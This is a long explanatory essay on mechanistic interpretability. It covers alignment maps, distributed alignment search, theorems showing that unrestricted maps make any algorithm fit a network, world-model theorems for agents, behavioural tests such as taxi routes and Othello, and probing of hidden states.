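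In trained networks, one unit often contributes to several variables. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map to the hidden state. This is an invertible function that converts the list of activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. They then look for a constructive abstraction in these coordinates. To intervene on a variable, they apply the map, overwrite that variable's coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

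Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under some alignment map from a permitted class. Their definition does not specify the class, and the choice matters a great deal.

### A circuit that never computes B2

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with another circuit for the equality puzzle. It has two inner variables, E1 and E2. E1 is 1 if the first pair matches. E2 is the answer to the whole puzzle, which the circuit computes in one step from all four items, and the output C copies E2. No variable stores whether the second pair matches, and E1 does not affect any other variable.

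Now let B1 equal E1, and let B2 be 1 if E1 and E2 are equal and 0 otherwise:

| E1 | E2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule is invertible because every combination of E1 and E2 gives a different combination of B1 and B2. It also gives the right values, because anyone who knows the final answer and whether the first pair matches can work out whether the second pair does. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, E1 is 1 and E2 is 0, so B2 is 0.

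The interventions also match, but they involve replacing rules as well as setting values. To set B2 to 1, we replace the rule for E2 with one that copies E1. On the input above, E2 becomes 1 and the answer flips from no to yes, as it does in the circuit with three checks. To set B1 to 0, we set E1 to 0 and make E2 equal 1 if the third and fourth items differ and 0 otherwise. These replacements are modular, meaning we can change B1 without disturbing B2 and make the two changes in either order.

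Under this alignment map, the circuit with E1 and E2 becomes the circuit with three checks. If the permitted class of maps includes this one, the first circuit implements the second. Many people would say that it does not, because the first circuit never stores the result of comparing the third item with the fourth.

### Searching for an alignment map

Nobody could try every possible alignment map by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised a method called distributed alignment search, which finds one by training. They explain the idea with a tiny network that computes AND, so that it should answer yes only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden units are

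h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

To test the guess that h1 holds p and h2 holds q, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace h1 with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess is right, p and q are now both 1 and the output should be yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs no.

The guess fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads each variable over both hidden units. If we rotate the hidden state back, the two new coordinates are exactly p and q. We can then set the first coordinate to 1 and reapply the original rotation, which puts 0.60 and 1.28 in the hidden units. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

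An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal state during a run on one input with its value from a run on another. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the network's internal state that makes this accuracy as high as possible. The researcher first decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The program then draws pairs of inputs, uses the algorithm to predict the answer after each swap, makes the swap in the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation slightly to make that answer more likely. It never changes the network's weights.

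Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a small network they had trained on the equality puzzle and found a rotation with 100% accuracy. They needed the rotation because they had been unable to match B1 and B2 to separate sets of units. They base their conclusion that the network implements a symbolic algorithm on this result.

They also reached 100% with a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and the algorithm had a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split the coordinates for this variable into separate records of the two words. The model had stored the words, which are enough to work out whether the first entails the second, but not the result itself. In the equality network, by contrast, they could not split B1 and B2 into records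 of the separate items. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network has computed the algorithm's variable, even when rotations are the only maps allowed.

### A theorem like Putnam's

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function can be an alignment map. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

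- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, and for each possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
- The network is big enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own unit, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
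- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from runs on other inputs, including runs that already contain interventions. It does not cover setting hidden states to arbitrary values.

The condition about different hidden states corresponds to Putnam's assumption that a rock is never in the same total state twice. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet it if activations are real numbers with unlimited digits. They also checked 1,280,000 hidden states of a small trained network, with ten random seeds, and found no repeats. The condition about answers can fail because a language model may be unable to produce certain words, but this seems uncommon in practice.

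The hand-built network does not meet the conditions because some of its inputs produce the same hidden state. But if we add the four spare units that copy its inputs, we can use the rival circuit with D1 and D2 to follow the main steps of the proof in that layer.

The proof applies an alignment map to the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce, so that every coordinate of the result has a different value for each input. Such a map exists because these hidden states are countable and the real numbers are not. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, so we can read D1 from one coordinate and D2 from another. Each coordinate works like one of Chalmers's input memories.

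The proof then has to handle swaps, after which the coordinate for D1 may come from one input, the coordinate for D2 from another, and the rest from a third. With triangles and squares there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such combinations. In 16 of them, all the coordinates come from the same input. The other 4,080 match no ordinary hidden state, so we can choose which hidden state each of them converts back into. We choose an unused one from which the network gives the answer that the rival circuit predicts. There is always one available, because a whole region of hidden states leads to each answer.

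For example, on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), setting D2 to 1 should change the rival circuit's output from no to yes. Changing the spare copy of A4 would not do this, but the alignment map can convert the new combination into a hidden state where all four working units are zero, and the network then outputs yes. Although we nominally changed only D2, the map also changed the units that determine the output.

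For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats these steps for each layer. Chalmers had argued that no physically possible system could store the growing records this kind of trick needs. The proof avoids this problem because a real number can hold a record of any length. Actual computers store each activation with limited precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A more basic objection is that the map contains a separately chosen answer for every swap, so the map itself performs the rival circuit's computation, which is what Aaronson's test is meant to detect.

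### Experiments with simple and powerful maps

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, so each variable must correspond to a set of units. The linear map is essentially the rotation from distributed alignment search. The nonlinear map is an invertible neural network.

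They first used a small network with three layers of 16 units, which solved the equality puzzle more than 99% of the time. They compared it with three algorithms that give the same answers:

| Algorithm | Inner variables | Accuracy with linear maps | Accuracy with nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | B1 and B2 | Falls substantially in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
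| Left comparison only | B1 | Falls substantially in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Copy of the first item | A1 | About 50% | About 50% |

The identity map generally did worst. The linear results seem to show where the comparisons are in the network, but this pattern disappears with the nonlinear map. The most powerful maps reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights. Simpler maps gradually caught up as training went on.

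The map was probably too small to do better than the 50% in the last row of the table, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The result therefore probably doesn't contradict the theorem. When the researchers trained the map on 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of them right, but when they trained it on 1,280,000, it could not get above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on.

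The task was probably so hard because the network kept the details of the individual items only as tiny differences between hidden states. In the third layer, the closest hidden states that agreed on both B1 and B2 were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states that disagreed on at least one. This is modest evidence that the network works with the two comparisons, because recovering anything else requires a much more complex map.

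In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The task involved three pairs, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. Another separately checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then answers yes if both checks succeed.

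Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first of these algorithms. In its second layer, the identity and linear maps gave perfect accuracy for that algorithm and about 75% for the alternative. For a network trained to use the alternative, they gave perfect accuracy for the alternative and about 65% for the first algorithm. Nonlinear maps gave almost perfect accuracy for both algorithms on both networks. So only the identity and linear maps showed which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

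### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The same researchers then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

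Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But nonlinear maps gave perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The trained versions of the two smallest models, which could not do the task, also aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map had almost perfect accuracy from the start. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

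The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it requires the network to solve the task. An untrained model can't fully satisfy the definition of abstraction either, because swapping in values from the same sentence changes nothing, and the model gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. But randomly chosen swaps rarely include this case, and in all the others the map can make the model give the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that a network can get a perfect score without running the algorithm or even being able to do the task.

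A low score can also be misleading. When the researchers trained a map for the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that there was no alignment. They also trained maps for five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, and found no good alignment for one of them, although that model had learned the task.

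### Allowing only linear maps

One response to these results is to permit only linear maps. When the researchers knew which algorithm was right, linear maps identified it. They would also exclude the re-description of the circuit with E1 and E2, because B2 has to be 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no weighted sum, even with a constant added, produces that pattern. Linear maps are also a natural choice because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous one, so the next layer can easily use a value that a linear map can find.

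However, networks can store variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the list by the vector's size. A search restricted to linear maps could miss a variable stored this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but much of the research they review assumes linear storage, so that research was unlikely to reveal one.

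Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss real structure if they allow only linear maps, but will find whatever they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of the Pythia results, but say they cannot justify this formally. A linear map's accuracy was also sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves.

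### Testing the map on new inputs

Another response is to require the map to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked for the untrained model with 410 million weights. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms in networks, includes a similar test, using a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in its public data.

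This requirement distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, but it may not distinguish a trained network that runs the algorithm from one that does not. Training on ordinary text may lead a model to treat unfamiliar names much like familiar ones, and a powerful map could use that similarity even if the model never kept track of the giver. Repeating the test on the trained model with 31 million weights, which cannot do the task, could help settle this, but the researchers reported the test only for the largest model.

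The requirement is also consistent with the theorem. The proof constructs a map for all possible inputs at once, so if the inputs include every possible name, there are no new names on which the map could fail. The requirement excludes maps learned from a sample that fit only that sample. This is useful in practice, but it makes the verdict depend partly on how the researcher looked for the map.

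### Accepting the theorem and asking more of explanations

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. They are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm if any alignment map at all makes the two match. They think of a causal explanation as something we can use to control a system and to work out what would happen if things were different. An unrestricted alignment map does this perfectly, at least in principle, because it pairs every intervention on the algorithm with one on the network. They suggest that we can even read the proof as a recipe for constructing these interventions.

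But they think some true claims of implementation explain little. If we only wanted to understand how one network handles a fixed list of inputs, they think such a claim would give us almost everything we could want. Usually, though, we have seen only a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. For that, the network has to encode the algorithm in a way that is native to how it works, so that a new kind of item, such as an arrow, leads to the right value of B2. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Their position fits the forecasting results of Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to predict when language models would succeed on altered tasks.

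A drawback of this position is that it makes "this network implements a symbolic reasoner" true of almost any network that solves a reasoning task. The disagreement is then about whether the description is explanatory, which Geiger, Harding and Icard do not define as precisely as implementation. The control that the map provides is also of limited use, because controlling D2 in the hand-built network would require a map that already contained the rival circuit's answer to every swap.

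Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss networks that match an algorithm almost perfectly. Strictly speaking, a network that makes an occasional mistake implements a different algorithm, one that includes the mistake. They suggest that the simpler but less accurate algorithm may still be the better explanation, partly because simple algorithms may be more useful for prediction. If we always preferred the exact match, it would be hard to say that a network's internal states ever misrepresent anything.

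### A valid abstraction that names the wrong cause

All these responses mainly address maps that are too powerful. Jørgensen's post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case with a very simple map. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X1 determines the output and X2 is irrelevant. But suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

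The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We match Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5. If the input is (0, 0) and we set X3 to 1, the output becomes 1, so X2, X3 and X5 are 0, 1 and 1. Setting Y2 to 1 in the chain gives the same values. The other interventions on Y2 also match, so the abstraction is valid on Jørgensen's formal definition. Yet it implies that X2 causes the output, and for the input (1, 0) the chain predicts an output of 0, but the model's output is 1.

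Limiting the complexity of maps would not help here, because this map only reads off single variables. Testing on new inputs would help, but only if X1 and X2 differ in some of them. One commenter on the post suggested adding an explicit condition to the abstraction, "X1 equals X2". Jørgensen replied that the condition would make its predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter pointed out that any abstraction can fail on untried inputs, because the model might do something completely different on them. Jørgensen agreed, but said the main point was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the original two inputs.

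Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter standard that seems to address this. An ordinary constructive abstraction only has to reproduce the effects of interventions. Their mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule in the simple model to correspond to a specific part of the detailed model. Running that part and then translating its output must give the same result as translating its inputs and then applying the rule. In Jørgensen's case, the rule that Y2 copies Y1 would need a part of the detailed model that takes X2 and produces X3. No such part exists because X3 depends only on X1.

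The hand-built network has the right parts, at least for triangles and squares. Its third and fourth units take only the last two items and compute the verdict on them, and its later layers compare the two verdicts. The circuit with E1 and E2 fails the stricter standard as it stands, because the only rule that uses the last two items also uses the first two. But it passes if we first apply the alignment map, because the re-described circuit is the one with three checks. So the stricter standard still needs some limit on alignment maps. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the standard.

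## What behaviour can show

Matching an algorithm's variables to a network's hidden states requires access to those states. People who use a commercial language model or study an animal can usually observe only its responses. Responses alone are not enough to distinguish the 81-row lookup table from the circuit with three checks. It is less clear how far this applies to tasks for which a table would be impossibly large.

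### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, and a large team of programmers lists all the strings in which one party's replies make sense. When the user types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

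Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything the user might have typed, as well as to what the user did type. Block still concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies. He thought it also depends on how a system produces them, though he allowed that Martians might be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is about the word "intelligence", whereas a claim about algorithms needs only Block's weaker point that two systems can take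 different steps even if they would give the same answers to every possible input. A condition on what a system would answer to other inputs is therefore much weaker than Chalmers's requirement, which concerns transitions between internal states.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it is too big to exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The machine would then have to store (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.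 An earlier paper by the same author argues that no memorising machine could pass the test.

Size matters more when we ask what a real system does. A network with billions of weights can't store 10^1500 strings, so if it converses sensibly on whatever people raise, it isn't looking up whole conversations. But this inference depends on how much the network can store as well as how it behaves, and it leaves many possibilities open. Block suggested a hybrid that stores fewer conversations and fills the gaps with tricks, such as choosing stock replies by keyword. He also imagined a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body.

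### Good regulators

Some researchers have tried to prove that competent behaviour requires a model of the world, whatever the system's design. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Conant and Ashby proved a weaker claim than their title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose two responses to a disturbance have the same effect. A regulator that picks between them at random does as well as one that always uses the first, but only the simpler regulator's response is a fixed function of the disturbance.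 Conant and Ashby counted such a function as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens would count as a model of its surroundings.

### Agents that adapt to changes

We can draw a stronger conclusion by demanding more of the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment.

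Suppose an agent gains a point if it carries an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and it rains on 80% of days. Someone then prevents the rain on a fraction q of days. The chance of rain falls to 0.8 × (1 − q), and the best decision changes from carrying the umbrella to leaving it when that chance reaches one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who didn't know how often it rained could work it out from the q at which the agent switched, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Changes to other variables, such as clouds, show which of them cause rain.

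Richens and Everitt proved that such switches reveal the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's score. Their proof requires an optimal decision rule for every mixture of changes of this kind. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers forecasting but not a robot that moves things around. Exceptions occur only in finely tuned environments. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may leave out weak causal links.

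### A world model from an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act on their surroundings. Here a world model is an approximation to the transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The conditions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
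- The transition probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Write P for a true transition probability and P̂ for the estimate that an observer extracts from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

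|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. The agent must push it ten times, returning to the closed door after each attempt, and bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. Each bet requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

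The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than r" while r is six or less, and switches to "at most r" when r reaches seven. An observer who sees the switch at seven can conclude that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range, but it is wider for an imperfect agent, which may switch early or late.

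Under the bound, greater depth can make up for lower competence. If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an optimal agent, 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5, and 0.20 for one with δ = 0.9. Raising n to 1,001 lowers the limit for δ = 0.9 to 0.065. For a rare event with P = 0.001 and n = 101, the limit is 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, which is more than four times P. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve immediately, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

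Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of experience and repeated each experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error was still low and fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

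Others have since relaxed the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. For random choices, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose its bet on the door by tossing a coin would succeed half the time whatever the probability. That is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states by repeatedly restarting the environment, and find that imperfect restarts add only a small error.

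### Reading off a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy, the rule that fixes its actions, encodes a world model. They say it does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that follows a lookup table can meet every condition of the theorem without planning. The table has a row for every combination of goal, progress towards the goal and current state, and each row gives the best action. For any fixed n, the table is finite. The observer can extract the door's probability from it, but the agent only looks up one row at a time and never calculates with that probability. Whoever wrote the table needed to know the probability, much as Block's programmers needed to understand conversation.

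The theorem also doesn't show that any particular hidden state contains the model. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine its actions. But the observer combines the agent's choices on many bets. Each choice shows only whether the probability is above or below some threshold, so no single hidden state has to contain its value. The theorem supports only one of the three conditions that Geiger, Harding and Icard place on representation, the one about information, and only for the agent's behaviour as a whole.

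The extraction is still very different from Putnam's labelling of a rock. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and the observer only has to find a switching point and turn it into a probability. The agent's choices supply the information, so the result does well on Aaronson's test of whether the mapping itself does the computation. Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a stricter definition, which requires the robot vacuum's motor commands to depend on the room through its internal record of position.

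An agent might also have a mistaken model of its own, whereas the theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent did nearly as well as possible when performance is measured using that model. But that version assumes the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

### Interpreting a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

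Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs that follow this rule. Answering this requires knowing how each input changes the states, which behaviour alone does not reveal. An interpretation consists of a model of how hidden causes produce the inputs and a map that assigns a belief to each state. It is consistent if, after any input the model allows, the map assigns the machine's new state the belief that Bayes' theorem requires.

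One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. We can interpret it as trying to find out which way a coin is biased, given that it lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. The odds that it favours heads are then 3^k to 1 when the counter stands at k. But we could equally suppose that the two possible biases are 90% and 10%, which makes the odds 9^k to 1:

| Counter | Belief that the coin favours heads, if the biases are 75% and 25% | The same belief, if the biases are 90% and 10% |
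|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% |

Both columns follow Bayes' theorem. In the first, for example, another head raises a belief of 75% to 90%, because the odds become 0.75 × 0.75 to 0.25 × 0.25, or 9 to 1. The counter's workings don't favour either column, though its designer's intentions might. Neither interpretation depends on what is producing the inputs, so the beliefs can be consistent but wrong.

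The requirement excludes some interpretations. If a finite machine can go from any state to any other on any input, the only consistent interpretations give every state the same belief. We can therefore learn something about a system's dynamics from knowing that it is a Bayesian reasoner in this sense, but more than one set of beliefs will usually fit.

The 2025 paper by Virgo and colleagues applies a similar idea to regulators. It defines a belief as a set of possible states of the environment. For each state of the regulator, an observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states from which the regulator and environment will keep succeeding together. Using this definition, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, without Conant and Ashby's extra assumptions. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which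 has only one state and so a single unchanging belief, unlike a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that some models are trivial, and that the observer's choice of goal and boundary is part of any such description.

### Taxi routes and Othello games

None of these theorems can settle whether a particular trained network has a coherent picture of its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested this with networks trained on directions for taxi rides, where some routes were shortest paths and others were random walks. Vafa and colleagues then asked the networks for routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training.

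Their measures come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns finite automata. Two input sequences lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are acceptable after both. In the equality puzzle, two triangles and two squares lead to the same state, because any second pair gives the answer yes after both or after neither. In a city, two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. If a network accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other, no street map fits all its answers.

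"Compression precision" measures how often a network treats two routes to the same place alike. The network trained on random walks scored 100% when tested only on the next turn, but 50% when the test included longer continuations. Testing only the next turn would have suggested that the network had a perfect map.

The researchers applied the same measures to two networks that others had trained on the board game Othello, one on synthetic games and the other on championship games. They also forced detours by replacing a network's predicted move with another legal one. The network trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. One plausible explanation is that strong players reach a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict their moves without learning rules that hold in other positions.

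A bad score on these tests shows that no single consistent map explains all of a network's answers. The network may still have an accurate map of part of the city, or a good map but a poor way of planning routes. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about agents that learn a world model but make mistakes when they plan with it.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict its domain well without having learned the theory that people use to explain it. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newton's law or only the paths. They trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force at each point of an orbit. Many laws fit a few examples, so the network's outputs on other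 orbits show how it tends to generalise. If it had been using Newton's law, those outputs should have followed that law.

The network predicted orbits very accurately. But symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, produced "a nonsensical force law" when applied to the network's force predictions.

This is strong evidence that the network would not apply Newton's law to new questions, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because the extra training changed its weights and trained it to produce a new kind of output. Also, the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does, so a network could predict the path from accelerations without representing forces.

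### Why new cases say more

Suppose a network has trained on 60 of the 81 inputs to the equality puzzle. We would expect perfect answers on those 60 whether it runs the three checks or has memorised a list. If it had memorised the list and guessed the other 21 answers by tossing a coin, it would get them all right about once in two million attempts. Perfect answers on the new inputs are therefore strong evidence against plain memorisation.

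A new case helps us choose between rival explanations only if they predict different responses to it. If the only shapes are triangles and squares, a network running the rival circuit with D1 and D2 would answer every new input correctly, so we would need a third shape to detect that circuit. Detours in Othello and questions about force also help, because someone who had learned the rules would respond to them differently from someone who had learned the usual patterns.

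Failure is also informative only if we know which part failed. For example, when the hand-built network gets (200, 0, 1, 0) wrong, a behavioural test can't show that the fault is in its last step.

Testing new cases cannot distinguish procedures that give the same output for every input. For example, the circuit with E1 and E2 gives the same answers as the three checks for any shapes an experimenter might add. Networks with equal accuracy can contain different circuits, and a large enough table of correct routes would pass the taxi test.

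## What decoding hidden states can show

To study more than a network's behaviour, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts the value of a chosen property from a hidden state. If a probe can predict B2, which records whether the second pair matches, the network may be storing that value. But the probe may instead be computing B2 from other information in the hidden state.

### How a probe works

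To train a probe for B2, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the hidden states, and label each state 1 if the second pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. They leave the network unchanged and adjust the probe's weights until its outputs fit the labels, then test the probe on inputs they held back. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the hidden units with a threshold. In the hand-built network, it could add the third and fourth units and output 0 if the total is above one half. With triangles and squares, this gives the right value of B2 for all sixteen inputs.

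The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. With three equally common shapes, the shapes in the second pair differ two-thirds of the time, so a probe that ignores the hidden state and always outputs 0 is 67% accurate. A much higher score shows that the hidden states contain information about B2 that this kind of probe can extract.

The network may still not use that information. In one version of the hand-built network, four spare units copy the inputs and have no outgoing connections. The rival circuit's variable D1 is 1 if the first and third items are the same. No linear probe can get D1 right on more than twelve of the sixteen inputs, but a probe with a hidden layer can subtract the copy of A3 from the copy of A1 and get all sixteen right. The network never compares those two items, and the units the probe reads have no effect on the network's answer. Allowing only linear probes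 would exclude D1, but a linear probe could still read A1 perfectly from its unused copy.

A successful probe therefore supplies a mapping, which is all the simple mapping account requires. This mapping is better than Putnam's because it also works on inputs not used to construct it. But it does not show what causes the hidden state or what would happen if the hidden state were different.

### Controls

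In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to recover the labels from a language model's hidden states. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising which word has which label. If a probe were 97% accurate on parts of speech and 92% accurate on random labels, its part-of-speech score would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

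Researchers also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some information about its input, so the difference between the two probes' scores is a better measure of what training has added than the trained network's score alone.

A third safeguard is to limit the probe's complexity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, warn that an expressive enough probe may compute or memorise a property instead of extracting it. A strong probe can find almost anything, but one that is too weak can miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty with alignment maps.

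### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known use of probes to find a world model involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours, which depend on all the earlier moves.

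Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the earlier moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own symbol, and nothing in the input indicated the rules, the board, or which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings.

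They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

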